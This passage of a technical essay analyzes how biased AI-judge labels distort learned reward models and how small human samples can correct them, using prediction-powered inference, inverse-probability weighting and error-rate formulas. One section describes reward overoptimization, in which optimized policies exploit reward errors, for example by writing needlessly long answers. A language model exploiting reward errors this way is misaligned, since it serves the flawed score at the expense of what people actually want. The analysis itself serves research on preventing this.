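Substituting this into the equation and solving for the error in the weights gives

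$$\theta_* - \theta_0 \approx I^{-1}\, E\big[(\tilde g - g)\, d\big], \qquad I = E\big[g(1-g)\, d d^\top\big].$$

The information matrix $I$ measures how precisely each weight could be estimated from human labels on these comparisons. Because the formula uses its inverse, the same labeling error shifts a weight more when the data contain little information about it, for instance because its feature hardly varies between responses.

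Economists have the same problem when survey respondents misreport whether they take part in a government program. Denteh and Nguimkeu (2025), in *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation*, derive the bias for a general model of yes-or-no answers. With the logistic function, their formula becomes the one above, except that theirs is exact because they evaluate the matrix at weights somewhere between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_*$.

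The formula does not contain the rate at which the judge agrees with people. Suppose 70% of people prefer $A$ in a comparison, and the judge picks $A$ at random 70% of the time. The judge will agree with a randomly chosen person only 58% of the time, yet it causes no bias because $\tilde g = g$. Denteh and Nguimkeu describe this exceptional case, in which errors in the two directions balance exactly, and note that a researcher could not verify it. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of comparisons can still bias the learned reward substantially if its errors on the other 10% all favor the longer answer.

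### More AI labels, or a few human ones

If people like two answers equally but an AI judge's log-odds favor the first by 0.5, the judge picks the first answer 62% of the time. With 50 AI labels, a typical 95% interval for the reward gap runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, which includes the true value of 0. With 5,000 labels, it runs from 0.44 to 0.56, which excludes 0. As with voluntary feedback, more labels reduce the variance but not the bias.

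An estimate from $n$ human labels on the same pair has no such bias, and its standard error is about $2/\sqrt{n}$. With 16 human labels the standard error is 0.5, which equals the judge's bias. By that measure, an unlimited number of this judge's labels gives an estimate about as accurate as one from 16 human labels.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) divides a reward model's error into two parts. The stochastic error comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as the dataset grows. The approximation error comes from the limits of the network, and a larger network can reduce it. The analysis assumes that the labels come from the true preference model. AI labels add a third error, the AI judge's bias, which is not removed by collecting more comparisons or using a larger network.

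Many developers mix in some human labels. If a randomly chosen share $h$ of the comparisons has human labels, the average label is $h g + (1-h)\tilde g$. This differs from $g$ by $(1-h)(\tilde g - g)$, so the bias is multiplied by $1-h$. With 10% human labels, 90% of the bias remains, and halving it requires human labels on half the comparisons.

Xia and colleagues warn that simply mixing in a few human labels generally does not correct the bias and may reinforce it. Under the first-order formula, random mixing cannot reinforce the bias, but having people label only selected topics can. Suppose an AI judge overvalues length in stories and undervalues it in technical answers, and the two errors cancel in the single weight that the reward gives to length. If people then label only the technical answers, they remove one of the errors, and the reward begins to favor long answers everywhere.

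### Random flips

The mildest kind of error is unrelated to the content of the responses. If the judge's labels match human labels except that a random 20% are flipped, a preference probability $p$ becomes $0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$. For a true reward gap of 1, the probability falls from 73% to 64%, and a reward model that can fit each gap separately will learn a gap of 0.57. For a true gap of 3, the probability falls from 95% to 77%, and the learned gap is 1.22. No learned gap can exceed 1.39, because even when humans unanimously prefer one response, only 80% of the labels favor it.

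*Pseudo-likelihood and bootstrapped pseudo-likelihood inference in logistic regression model with misclassified responses* (Chatterjee and Bandyopadhyay, 2016) likewise warns that ignoring such errors can severely bias the estimates toward zero. The first-order formula predicts 0.53 for the gap of 1, which is close to the exact answer, but −1.0 for the gap of 3, which has the wrong sign. The approximation is reliable only when the difference between the judge's probabilities and the human ones is small compared with $g(1-g)$, which is itself small for lopsided preferences.

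In this example, flipping labels doesn't change the order of the responses, so the flips may not show up in the usual tests. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that reward models kept their accuracy until 30–40% of labels were flipped, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that reward models' benchmark scores remained competitive under 25% random noise.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that accuracy counts a prediction as correct whenever the preferred response gets a probability above 50%, so a gap of 0.57 scores as well as a gap of 1. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also used accuracy benchmarks in its noise test.

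The flips shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. A gap that should be three times as large as another ends up only about twice as large, and the reward understates how much people dislike the worst answers. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, it would do little harm, because a developer could offset it by weakening the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point.

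Some errors that look systematic also just shrink the learned reward gap. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer it reads first, and the developer randomizes the order. If the true gap is 1, the judge picks the better answer 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, which gives a learned gap of 0.80. The reward has no feature for position, so it can't learn to favor the first answer.

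### A judge that favors length

Length is different because it belongs to the response. Let $\ell$ be the difference in length between $A$ and $B$, in standard deviations, and suppose the judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each standard deviation of extra length:

$$\tilde g = \sigma(\theta_0^\top d + 0.5\,\ell).$$

If length is one of the reward's features, the fitted weights are exactly the human weights with 0.5 added to the weight on length. Suppose a long answer scores 0.4 lower on the human reward than a short one but is one standard deviation longer. People prefer the short answer 60% of the time, but because of the judge's error, the learned reward scores the long one 0.1 higher.

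Leaving length out of the reward's features does not solve the problem. Suppose the reward includes a feature for the amount of detail that has a 0.6 correlation with length. When the gaps are small, the weight on detail rises by about 0.3 under the first-order formula, because detail is now the best available predictor of the judge's choices. The reward will then overvalue detail even in short answers.

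People may also prefer longer answers, so a judge's preference for them is an error only where it differs from people's. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, therefore compared judges with human choices in a public dataset of conversations. The judge's error rate was higher when people had chosen the shorter answer than when they had chosen the longer one, by 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, two models long since superseded.

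Part of such a difference can arise without bias in the sense used here. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and a judge independently does the same, the judge is wrong in 60% of the cases where a person chose the shorter answer and in 40% of the cases where a person chose the longer one. The difference is 0.2, even though $\tilde g = g$. To find the bias that reaches the reward, a developer has to compare how often the judge and people choose the longer answer on similar pairs of answers.

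A developer who suspects that the judge favors longer answers might ask people to recheck only the comparisons in which it chose the longer one. Survey interviewers in Ghana did a similar one-sided check when they asked people who reported having public health insurance to show their card, but did not check those who said they had none. Denteh and Nguimkeu show that correcting only the "yes" answers does not in itself reduce the bias and can reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

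The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time. If people recheck only the labels that favor the longer answer and independently reverse half of them, 31% of the final labels favor it. The fitted reward gap goes from 0.5 in favor of the longer answer to 0.8 against it.

### A judge that always picks the likelier answer

A judge that estimates human preferences perfectly and always outputs the likelier choice agrees with people as often as any rule can. If 73% of people prefer $A$ in a comparison, the judge outputs $A$ every time. The gradient with respect to the reward gap is $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, which is positive at every finite gap, so training keeps pushing the gap up. As *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, reaching a target probability of 1 requires an infinite gap in both reward modeling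 and DPO.

The gap grows more slowly as it widens. If a developer trains on this one comparison with small, equal steps, each further unit of gap eventually takes about 2.7 times as much training as the last. The final gap depends on when the developer stops, not on whether the original preference was 73% or 95%. According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), which credits the argument to earlier work by Azar and colleagues, a stronger penalty in DPO for leaving the starting point can slow the approach to the extreme solution but can't change where training ends up.

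The rule also exaggerates any bias large enough to change the winner. In the earlier example, the length-favoring judge gave the longer answer a probability of only 52%, but if it outputs the likelier choice, the longer answer wins every time. If the short answer had been better by 0.6 instead of 0.4, it would have won every time, and the labels would not have shown the bias.

### Best guesses and random draws

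The problem with using the more likely choice as the label is one example of a general problem with imputing best guesses. In *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, van Buuren (2026) demonstrates the general problem with simulated numerical data. He generated two populations of a million cases each, with two predictors and an outcome for every case. The predictors explained much of the outcome in one population and little of it in the other. He then drew samples of 1,000, deleted half of the outcomes, filled the gaps in two ways and averaged the results over 200 repetitions.

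One method filled each gap with the value that a regression predicted, which is the best single guess. The other added random noise to that value, with the same spread as the regression's own errors. The results for the population with weak predictors, with outcomes missing completely at random, were as follows:

| Quantity | True value | Best guesses | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the imputed values | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
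| Standard deviation of the outcome | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Share of cases above the true 90th percentile | 10.0% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation with the first predictor | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Slope, predicting the outcome | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slope, predicting the first predictor from the outcome | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

Best guesses halved the error but made the outcome look less variable and more predictable than it was. Random draws preserved both its variability and its predictability. The distortions were smaller in the population with strong predictors, where best guesses raised the correlation only from 0.87 to 0.90. Van Buuren found the same pattern in widely used software. The program missForest, which is designed to predict accurately, produced similar distortions, while mice, which draws values at random, came close to the true values on nearly every measure.

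Ranking the methods by their error would favor the one that is worse for most later analyses. Agreement rates mislead in the same way when used to rank AI judges. On a comparison where people split 73 to 27, a judge that always picks $A$ agrees with a randomly chosen person 73% of the time, while a judge that picks $A$ with probability 73% agrees only 61% of the time. But the second judge's labels give the correct reward gap, while the first judge's labels push it toward infinity.

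The analogy to van Buuren's simulation is limited because his best guesses did not bias the slope for predicting the outcome, which is the closest counterpart to a reward's weights. His guesses were averages, which preserve that slope. A judge that must answer $A$ or $B$ can't output an average, so it rounds a probability of 0.73 up to 1, and this rounding biases the reward's weights.

### Hard, sampled and soft labels

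A developer can avoid the rounding by using the judge's probability in one of two ways. A hard label is the judge's likelier choice. A sampled label is a random draw, $A$ with probability $\tilde g$ and $B$ otherwise. A soft label is the probability itself, which the developer uses as the training target in place of 0 or 1. For a comparison on which people split 73 to 27, a judge with the right probability gives these results:

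| Target | Fitted gap (true value 1) | Errors left when the judge is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label, always 1 | Grows without limit | Lost strength of preference, plus any bias that changes the winner |
| Sampled label, 1 in 73% of draws | 1 on average | The judge's bias, plus sampling noise |
| Soft label, 0.73 | 1 | The judge's bias |

Sampled and soft labels lead to the same reward in the long run because the gradient depends on the label only through its average. A soft label gives the same result as infinitely many draws. With 100 draws at a probability of 73%, the standard error of the fitted reward gap is about 0.23, and it falls to 0.02 with 10,000 draws.

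The noise from sampling labels can matter in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They chose hard labels because sampled ones gave noisier results. The hard labels left the smaller reward models miscalibrated, so they rescaled those models' outputs using a separate set of soft labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a similar experiment with both hard and sampled labels. Sampling changed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels, but the reward models improved with more data in much the same way under both.

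Neither sampled nor soft labels correct a judge whose probabilities are wrong. An overconfident judge that doubles the log-odds would report 88% for a 73% preference, and training would fit a reward gap of 2 instead of 1. An analyst who treated soft labels as recorded human choices would see too little disagreement, as happens with van Buuren's best guesses. Sampled labels restore the disagreement, but proper imputation must also reflect uncertainty about the probability.

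*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also argues that matching the preference probability is the wrong goal. It compares standard DPO, which pushes the fitted probability toward 1, with a conservative version that stops at the soft label. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the conservative version fitted the preferences accurately, but its most likely action was a poor one that was common in the training data. Standard DPO moved toward better actions, and so did the paper's own method, which gives near-ties less weight.

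That result is a reason to optimize harder, but not to distort the reward. Multiplying the correct reward by a large enough constant would also have moved the model away from the common but poor action, while keeping the relative sizes of the reward gaps. Hard labels widen those gaps by amounts that depend on the training schedule.

### Why optimizing a policy amplifies the errors

A developer trains a language model, called the policy, against the reward. A response can score highly because people would like it or because of an error in the reward, and training favors the response either way.

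Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a prompt. Their quality, as people would judge it, and their length are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and people don't care about length. The learned reward is quality plus 0.5 times length. Across all answers the length term averages zero, so the reward looks unbiased. If the developer keeps only the highest-scoring answer, its expected score is 2.80. A formula from Gao and colleagues divides this score between quality and error in proportion to their variances, which are 1 and 0.25. On average, 2.24 of the score is therefore quality, and the other 0.56 is error because the chosen answer is 1.1 standard deviations longer than the average answer.

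With the correct reward, the developer would have obtained an answer with a quality of 2.51. Choosing from 10,000 answers instead of 100 increases the error in the winner's score from 0.56 to 0.86, even though the reward model is the same.

In this calculation, more selection still improves quality, though by less than the score suggests. But when Gao and colleagues optimized against their smaller reward models, the gold model's score rose at first and then fell. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and optimization will then produce answers far beyond the range where longer was better. They had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. In their experiments, a penalty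 for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping optimization early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model.

How much a reward error matters also depends on how close the alternatives are in quality. Luo and colleagues bound the loss from always choosing the highest-scoring response. In general, their bound is proportional to the cube root of the reward's mean squared error, so reducing that error eightfold only halves the bound. If the best response usually has a clear lead, the bound is closer to proportional to the squared error itself, because small errors rarely change which response scores highest. With AI labels, the squared error stops falling once only the judge's bias is left.

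Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. They measure the distance $K$ by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With $M$ comparisons, they prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of $\log M$ explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gain. They advise letting the budget $K$ grow in proportion to $\log M$, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

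The gold model in these experiments both supplied the labels and graded the results, so the labels had no bias relative to the grader. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own setup also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. A developer who counted AI labels toward $M$ would let the policy move furthest when the dataset was largest, even though adding labels would not reduce the judge's bias.

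## Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Adding AI labels does not reduce a judge's bias, but a developer can measure the bias by asking people to label a random sample of the same comparisons. If the judge favors a certain kind of response eight percentage points more often than people do in the sample, the developer can subtract eight points from the judge's figure for the rest. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) works this way and puts a confidence interval around the corrected figure. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions, for example of protein structures.

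### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons in which response $A$ always comes from a new version of a model and $B$ from the old one. The developer wants to know how often people prefer the new version. A judge labels all 10,000, and people label 500 that the developer draws at random. The labels on those 500 are as follows:

| | Person prefers A | Person prefers B | Total |
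|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks A | 270 | 70 | 340 |
| Judge picks B | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 500 |

The judge picks $A$ in 68% of these cases and people pick it in 60%, so the judge overstates the new version's share by 8 points. The judge disagrees with people in 20% of cases, but some of its errors go in opposite directions and cancel out. On the other 9,500 comparisons, the judge picks $A$ 70% of the time. PPI subtracts the 8 points, which gives an estimate of 62%. Using the human labels where they exist and uncorrected AI labels for the rest would have given 69.5%.

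With $n$ comparisons that have a human label and $m$ that have only an AI label, the estimate is

$$\hat P(Z=1) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{R_i=0} \hat Z_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{R_i=1} (\hat Z_i - Z_i).$$

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the correction the rectifier. Because the 500 are a random sample, the judge's average error on them differs from its average error on the rest only by chance, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. A poor judge only makes the interval wider.

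Each of the two averages contributes to the standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.194}{500} + \frac{0.21}{9{,}500}} \approx 0.020.$$

Here 0.194 is the variance of the 500 differences between the AI judge's label and the human label, each of which is 1, 0 or −1, and 0.21 is the variance of the AI labels. The standard error is 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 from the 500 human labels alone. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the 500 differences, so a million more AI labels would barely reduce it.

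PPI relies on the judge a little too heavily in this example. Its estimate equals the 60% from people plus 2 points, because the judge picks $A$ 2 points more often in the rest than in the sample. That treats each extra point in the judge's share as an extra point in the human share. But people in the sample prefer $A$ in 79% of the cases where the judge picks $A$ and in 19% of those where it picks $B$, so an extra point is worth only about 0.6. A later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the 2 points by a weight,

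$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z, \hat Z)}{(1 + n/m)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat Z)},$$

which is 0.58 here. The estimate becomes 61.2% and the standard error falls to 1.8 points. The developer would need about 730 human labels to do as well without the judge.

Without the weight, the correction can make the estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. If the judge and people disagreed in 25% of cases instead of 20%, with the same totals, PPI's standard error would be 2.3 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the AI labels.

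### From a share to a reward

The same correction applies to anything a developer estimates by minimizing an average loss $\ell$. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, write the general form as

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{R_i=0} \ell(\hat Z_i;\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{R_i=1} \big[\ell(\hat Z_i;\theta) - \ell(Z_i;\theta)\big].$$

The first average is the loss on AI labels. The second estimates how far that loss is from the loss human labels would have given. Using squared error as the loss gives the earlier formula for a share.

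When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the loss is logistic, the bracket simplifies to $(Z_i - \hat Z_i)\,\theta^\top d_i$. The correction to the gradient is then the average of $(\hat Z_i - Z_i)\,d_i$ over the human-labeled rows, which estimates $E[(\tilde g - g)\,d]$. This expectation determines the bias in the learned weights, so PPI measures the part of the judge's error that affects the reward, separately for each feature. If the judge favors long answers, the correction's entry for length will show that bias even when the judge's overall share for $A$ is right.

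Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their intervals are valid for convex problems, which include training only a reward model's final layer. The guarantee does not cover training the whole network. A flexible network can lower the corrected loss without limit by widening the reward gap on the few human-labeled rows where the person and the judge disagree. Pham and colleagues and Xia and colleagues use corrections of this general kind in training, but whether they help has to be tested by experiment.

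### The survey statisticians' version

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used the PPI formula since the 1970s. They had a predicted value for every member of a population, usually from a census or administrative records, and measured the real value for a sample. The difference estimator, from Cassel and colleagues (1976), adds the sample's average prediction error to the average prediction, as PPI does. PPI++ corresponds to the generalized regression estimator, whose weight is the slope from a regression of the true values on the predictions. Angelopoulos and colleagues had themselves noted the link between PPI and the difference estimator. In Mozer's view, PPI mainly extended the method beyond means and totals and provided accessible software.

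The older literature helps clarify which comparisons the estimate is about, which is easy to overlook. If the developer cares only about these 10,000, the 500 human labels already cover a twentieth of them, and the standard error is 1.9 points. If the 10,000 represent all the prompts users might send, the standard error is 2.0 points. The difference is small here but grows with the share that people label.

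Mozer also warns against applying one correction to several groups. Suppose half the comparisons are about writing and half about coding, and the judge overstates the new version's share by 12 points in writing and 4 in coding. Subtracting the average of 8 from both leaves writing 4 points too high and coding 4 points too low. The estimated difference between them is then off by 8 points, and a larger human sample would not reduce this error. Estimating the correction separately in each group fixes the problem, but each estimate then uses fewer human labels.

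Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, show that the benefit can be uneven. They estimated turnout by race in Florida from predictions of each voter's race, then applied PPI with the true race of 20% of voters. For white voters, the error fell from 0.96 percentage points to 0.02. For voters in the "other" category, the uncorrected error was 1.71 points even though the predictions were 96% accurate, and PPI reduced it to 0.58. For Black voters, the error rose from 0.10 to 0.18 because there was little bias to remove and the correction added noise.

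### When some comparisons are likelier to get a human label

Plain PPI assumes that human labels are missing completely at random. A developer who routes comparisons to people with unequal chances needs a weighted version. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that comparison $i$ gets a human label given its recorded data, and $N$ the total number of comparisons. The estimate is

$$\hat P(Z=1) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat Z_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Z_i - \hat Z_i)\right].$$

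Dividing by $\pi_i$ is called inverse-probability weighting, and it lets each human-labeled row stand for others like it. Statisticians call the full estimator augmented inverse-probability weighting because the predictions supplement the weighted human labels. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao developed this class of estimators in 1994 for regressions with missing data. If every row has a 5% chance of being labeled by a human, the estimator reduces to PPI, except that the judge's share is calculated over all 10,000 rows. The estimate in the example would then be 61.9%.

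Suppose a developer has 1,000 medical comparisons and 9,000 about cooking, and has people label a random half of the medical comparisons and a random tenth of the cooking ones. The AI judge overstates $A$ by 20 points on medical comparisons and 5 on cooking, so its average error across the whole set is 6.5 points. But 500 of the 1,400 human-labeled comparisons are medical, so the judge's unweighted average error on this sample is 10.4 points, and plain PPI would subtract too much. Weighting each medical row by 2 and each cooking row by 10 brings the average back to 6.5 points.

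This estimator is doubly robust, meaning it approaches the right answer if either the labeling probabilities or the predictions are right. With the correct probabilities, the weighted errors recover the judge's true average error, however inaccurate the judge is. If the probabilities are wrong but the predictions match people's average preference for every kind of comparison, the differences $Z_i - \hat Z_i$ average zero within each kind, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. Song and colleagues note that plain PPI lacks this property because it uses the same probability for every row.

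The second safeguard matters less to a developer than to a medical researcher who must guess why patients dropped out. A program chose which comparisons went to people, so the developer knows the selection probabilities if they were saved. But if annotators skip some of those comparisons, the probability that a label is recorded no longer matches the one in the log, and double robustness does not help when the skipping depends on the unseen judgment.

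The probabilities can even change as labels arrive. Platforms that rank models by human votes often use earlier votes to decide which two models to show next, for instance to separate two close competitors. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) weight each vote by the inverse of the platform's probability of choosing that pair at that moment, so a vote on an unlikely pair counts for more. If votes do not follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a ranking without these weights depends on which pairs the platform showed most often, and collecting more votes does not fix the problem. Their method also learns how heavily to weight the judge for each pair of models. It cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in synthetic tests. However, they prove that the platform must keep choosing some pairs at random if the judge is imperfect.

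*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to compare intervals with and without the correction. The researchers filled in preference probabilities with a machine-learning model and built 95% intervals for Bradley-Terry scores from 1,000 to 3,000 examples. Intervals that treated the predictions as correct contained the true scores in 5% to 9% of runs, and the corrected intervals did in 85% to 90%. Their method feeds an AI judge's output to a model that learns to predict human labels, rather than using it directly as the prediction, so the model can learn to ignore the output of a bad judge.

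Weighting becomes unstable when some comparisons have a very small probability of receiving a human label, which is how the overlap problem appears in practice. If that probability is one in a hundred, a single disagreement between the person and the AI judge moves the estimate for 10,000 comparisons by one percentage point. Frauen and colleagues suggest trimming or capping the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

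Which correction works best may depend on the data. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared PPI with design-based supervised learning, a doubly robust method that also relies on a planned labeling design. Across four collections of short English and German texts, both methods usually came closer to the reference results than a small set of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did better on average but was less consistent. The comparison assumed the expert labels were correct, as all these corrections assume of human labels.

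### How many human labels the correction saves

With unlimited AI labels and the best weight, the correction reduces the variance by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between AI and human labels. In the 10,000-comparison example, $\rho$ is 0.58, so the developer could save at most a third of the human labels.

Judges are often used to evaluate new models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the human labels needed by more than half. A simple case shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model gets 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the judge independently gets 5% wrong. When the two disagree, either is equally likely to be wrong, so half of the model's apparent errors are false alarms. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.45, just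 under the limit of 0.5. Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in practice than the limit allows.

That result concerns questions with correct answers, and the savings can be even smaller for preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer $A$ in half the comparisons and 30% prefer it in the other half, and the judge reports these probabilities perfectly. Each human label still depends largely on who happened to answer, so $\rho^2$ is only 0.16 and the best possible judge saves 16% of the human labels. If the splits were 90 to 10, it would save 64%.

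Small samples create a further problem because the developer has to estimate the weight $\lambda$ from the same few human labels. Earlier theory had shown that in very large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the exact variance for small samples and shows that PPI++ can be less precise in them. For normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ for the predictions to help. With 500 labels this threshold is 0.04, which almost any judge exceeds. But if the developer divides the 500 labels among 25 topics, each topic has 20 labels and the threshold rises to 0.24. It rises to 0.35 if the developer uses cross-fitting, which keeps the estimate unbiased by estimating the weight on one half of the labels and applying it to the other half.

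Mani and colleagues show that, without cross-fitting, the standard formula always gives a smaller variance than human labels alone would, even when the true variance is larger, so the developer cannot detect the increase from the usual standard error. In their test on protein data, with a correlation of 0.81, the intervals from 20 human labels contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the human labels alone.

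A developer can do more damage by using the same human labels to tune the judge and to measure its error. Suppose the developer trains the judge on the 500 human labels, or rewrites its instructions until it agrees with them, and then measures its error on those 500. The judge will look more accurate than it is on the other 9,500, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with actual and predicted house prices. When the prediction model had trained on the 1,000 labels used for the correction, plus 1,000 others, the 90% interval for the effect of income was a third as wide as the one from labels alone and contained the true value in 51% of runs. With a model that had never seen those labels, the interval contained the true value in about 90% of runs. A developer with no labels to spare can train on four fifths of them, correct on the remaining fifth, and repeat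 until each fifth has been used for correction.

### When people choose what to label

All of these methods require the human labels to be missing at random. Song and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't by making expensive homes more likely to have a recorded price. The dataset contains the true price at all 46,418 locations, so they could choose which prices to hide. In different runs, homes above the 60th or 80th price percentile were 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to be in the labeled sample as the rest. They then estimated how price depends on income, night-time lighting and road length, using five variants of PPI and the labels alone.

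Every method was biased, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger. Some estimates were close to the truth, but with no pattern an analyst could have relied on. The analysis without predictions was also biased, so the problem came from the sample and not from PPI. A similar problem would arise with preference labels if the human sample consisted of volunteers who respond more often when they like the flattering answer.

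### AI labels as error-prone measurements

A rival view treats the AI label as a faulty reading of the human judgment, like an imperfect test for a disease. The analyst estimates the test's error rates and works backward. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the judge picks $A$ when the person prefers $A$, and $q_0$ the probability that it picks $B$ when the person prefers $B$. If $\tilde p$ is the share of AI labels for $A$, then

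$$P(Z=1) = \frac{\tilde p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* applies it to AI judges. In the 10,000-comparison example, $q_1$ is 270 out of 300, or 0.90, and $q_0$ is 130 out of 200, or 0.65. With $\tilde p = 0.70$, the formula gives 63.6%.

If the judge had picked $A$ in 68% of the remaining comparisons, as it did in the sample, this formula and PPI would both have given exactly 60%. They differ in how much they make of the 2 extra points:

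| Method | Weight on the 2 points | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 60% | 2.2 points |
| PPI++ | 0.58 | 61.2% | 1.8 points |
| PPI | 1 | 62% | 2.0 points |
| Error-rate formula | 1.82 | 63.6% | about 3 points |

With a random human sample, all four methods approach the same answer as the sample grows. The error-rate formula is the least precise because it uses the 500 human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and doesn't use the share of those labels that favor $A$. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds that the formula's standard error grows in proportion to $1/(q_0+q_1-1)$, so it becomes useless as the judge gets closer to random guessing. PPI++ would give such a judge almost no weight.

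The ranking can reverse when the sample is not random. Suppose 1,000 users each see a different pair of answers, one blunt and one flattering. Half prefer the blunt answer, and as before 40% of those users respond, while 80% of the others do. The judge picks the blunt answer for 80% of the users who prefer it and 30% of those who don't, or 55% overall. Among the 600 users who respond, the judge picks the blunt answer in 47% of cases and the users pick it in 33%. PPI gives 42% if it averages the AI labels over all 1,000 comparisons and 54% if it averages them over the 400 without a response. With a random sample the two versions would nearly agree, so a gap this large suggests that the sample is not random. The error-rate formula gives $(0.55 + 0.70 - 1)/0.50$, which is 50%, the correct value.

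The recorded choices alone could not determine this share. The AI labels on the silent users' comparisons supply the missing information, provided that the judge has the same error rates for users who respond and users who do not when their preferences are the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* tested the error-rate formula by varying the share of positive cases in the human-labeled sample from 30% to 70%. The formula's average bias stayed below 0.007, while a method that learns to convert judge scores into human ratings was off by as much as 0.14 in either direction.

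The choice between weighted PPI and the error-rate formula depends on what determined which comparisons people labeled. If it was the AI label or other recorded data, weighted PPI is right and the raw error rates from the sample are distorted. If it was only the person's own preference, the error-rate formula is right and PPI is not. Voluntary feedback probably fits neither case. Users may respond mostly when one answer is clearly better, and an AI judge is more accurate on such pairs, so the error rates measured from their responses would be too low.

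Constant error rates are a strong assumption even without volunteers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often different reviewers of a paper make similar points. It estimated GPT-5.4's error rates from 164 hand-checked pairs and had to assume they held for all 65,704. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting the rates differ between groups of outputs.

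Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* that measurement-error methods typically require errors that are unrelated to the other variables in the analysis once the true value is known. This assumption is harder to defend for a learned reward. An AI judge that favors longer responses violates it, because its errors depend on length, which is a feature of the reward. Correcting the judge's labels with a single pair of error rates would leave a bias in the weight on length, whereas prediction-powered inference (PPI) with a random human sample estimates that bias directly.

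## What multiple imputation requires, and what repeated AI labels supply

Prediction-powered inference corrects one estimate at a time. Multiple imputation produces several completed datasets, and a developer can train on each in the ordinary way. The spread of the learned rewards should show how much uncertainty the missing human labels add. Repeated AI labels are a cheap way to fill in these datasets, but whether the spread reflects that uncertainty depends on why the labels vary.

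### Pooling five completed datasets

Suppose a developer fills in the missing labels in a preference dataset five times, fits a reward model to each completed dataset, and calculates the difference in reward between the same two responses each time. The differences are 0.80, 0.95, 1.10, 0.90 and 1.00. Each has a variance of 0.01, calculated as if people had supplied every label.

Write $\hat\Delta_m$ for the gap from dataset $m$, $V_m$ for its variance and $M$ for the number of datasets. Rubin's rules take the average gap $\bar\Delta$ as the estimate and give it the variance

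$$T = V_{\text{within}} + \Big(1+\frac{1}{M}\Big)V_{\text{between}},$$

$$V_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} V_m, \qquad V_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m} (\hat\Delta_m - \bar\Delta)^2.$$

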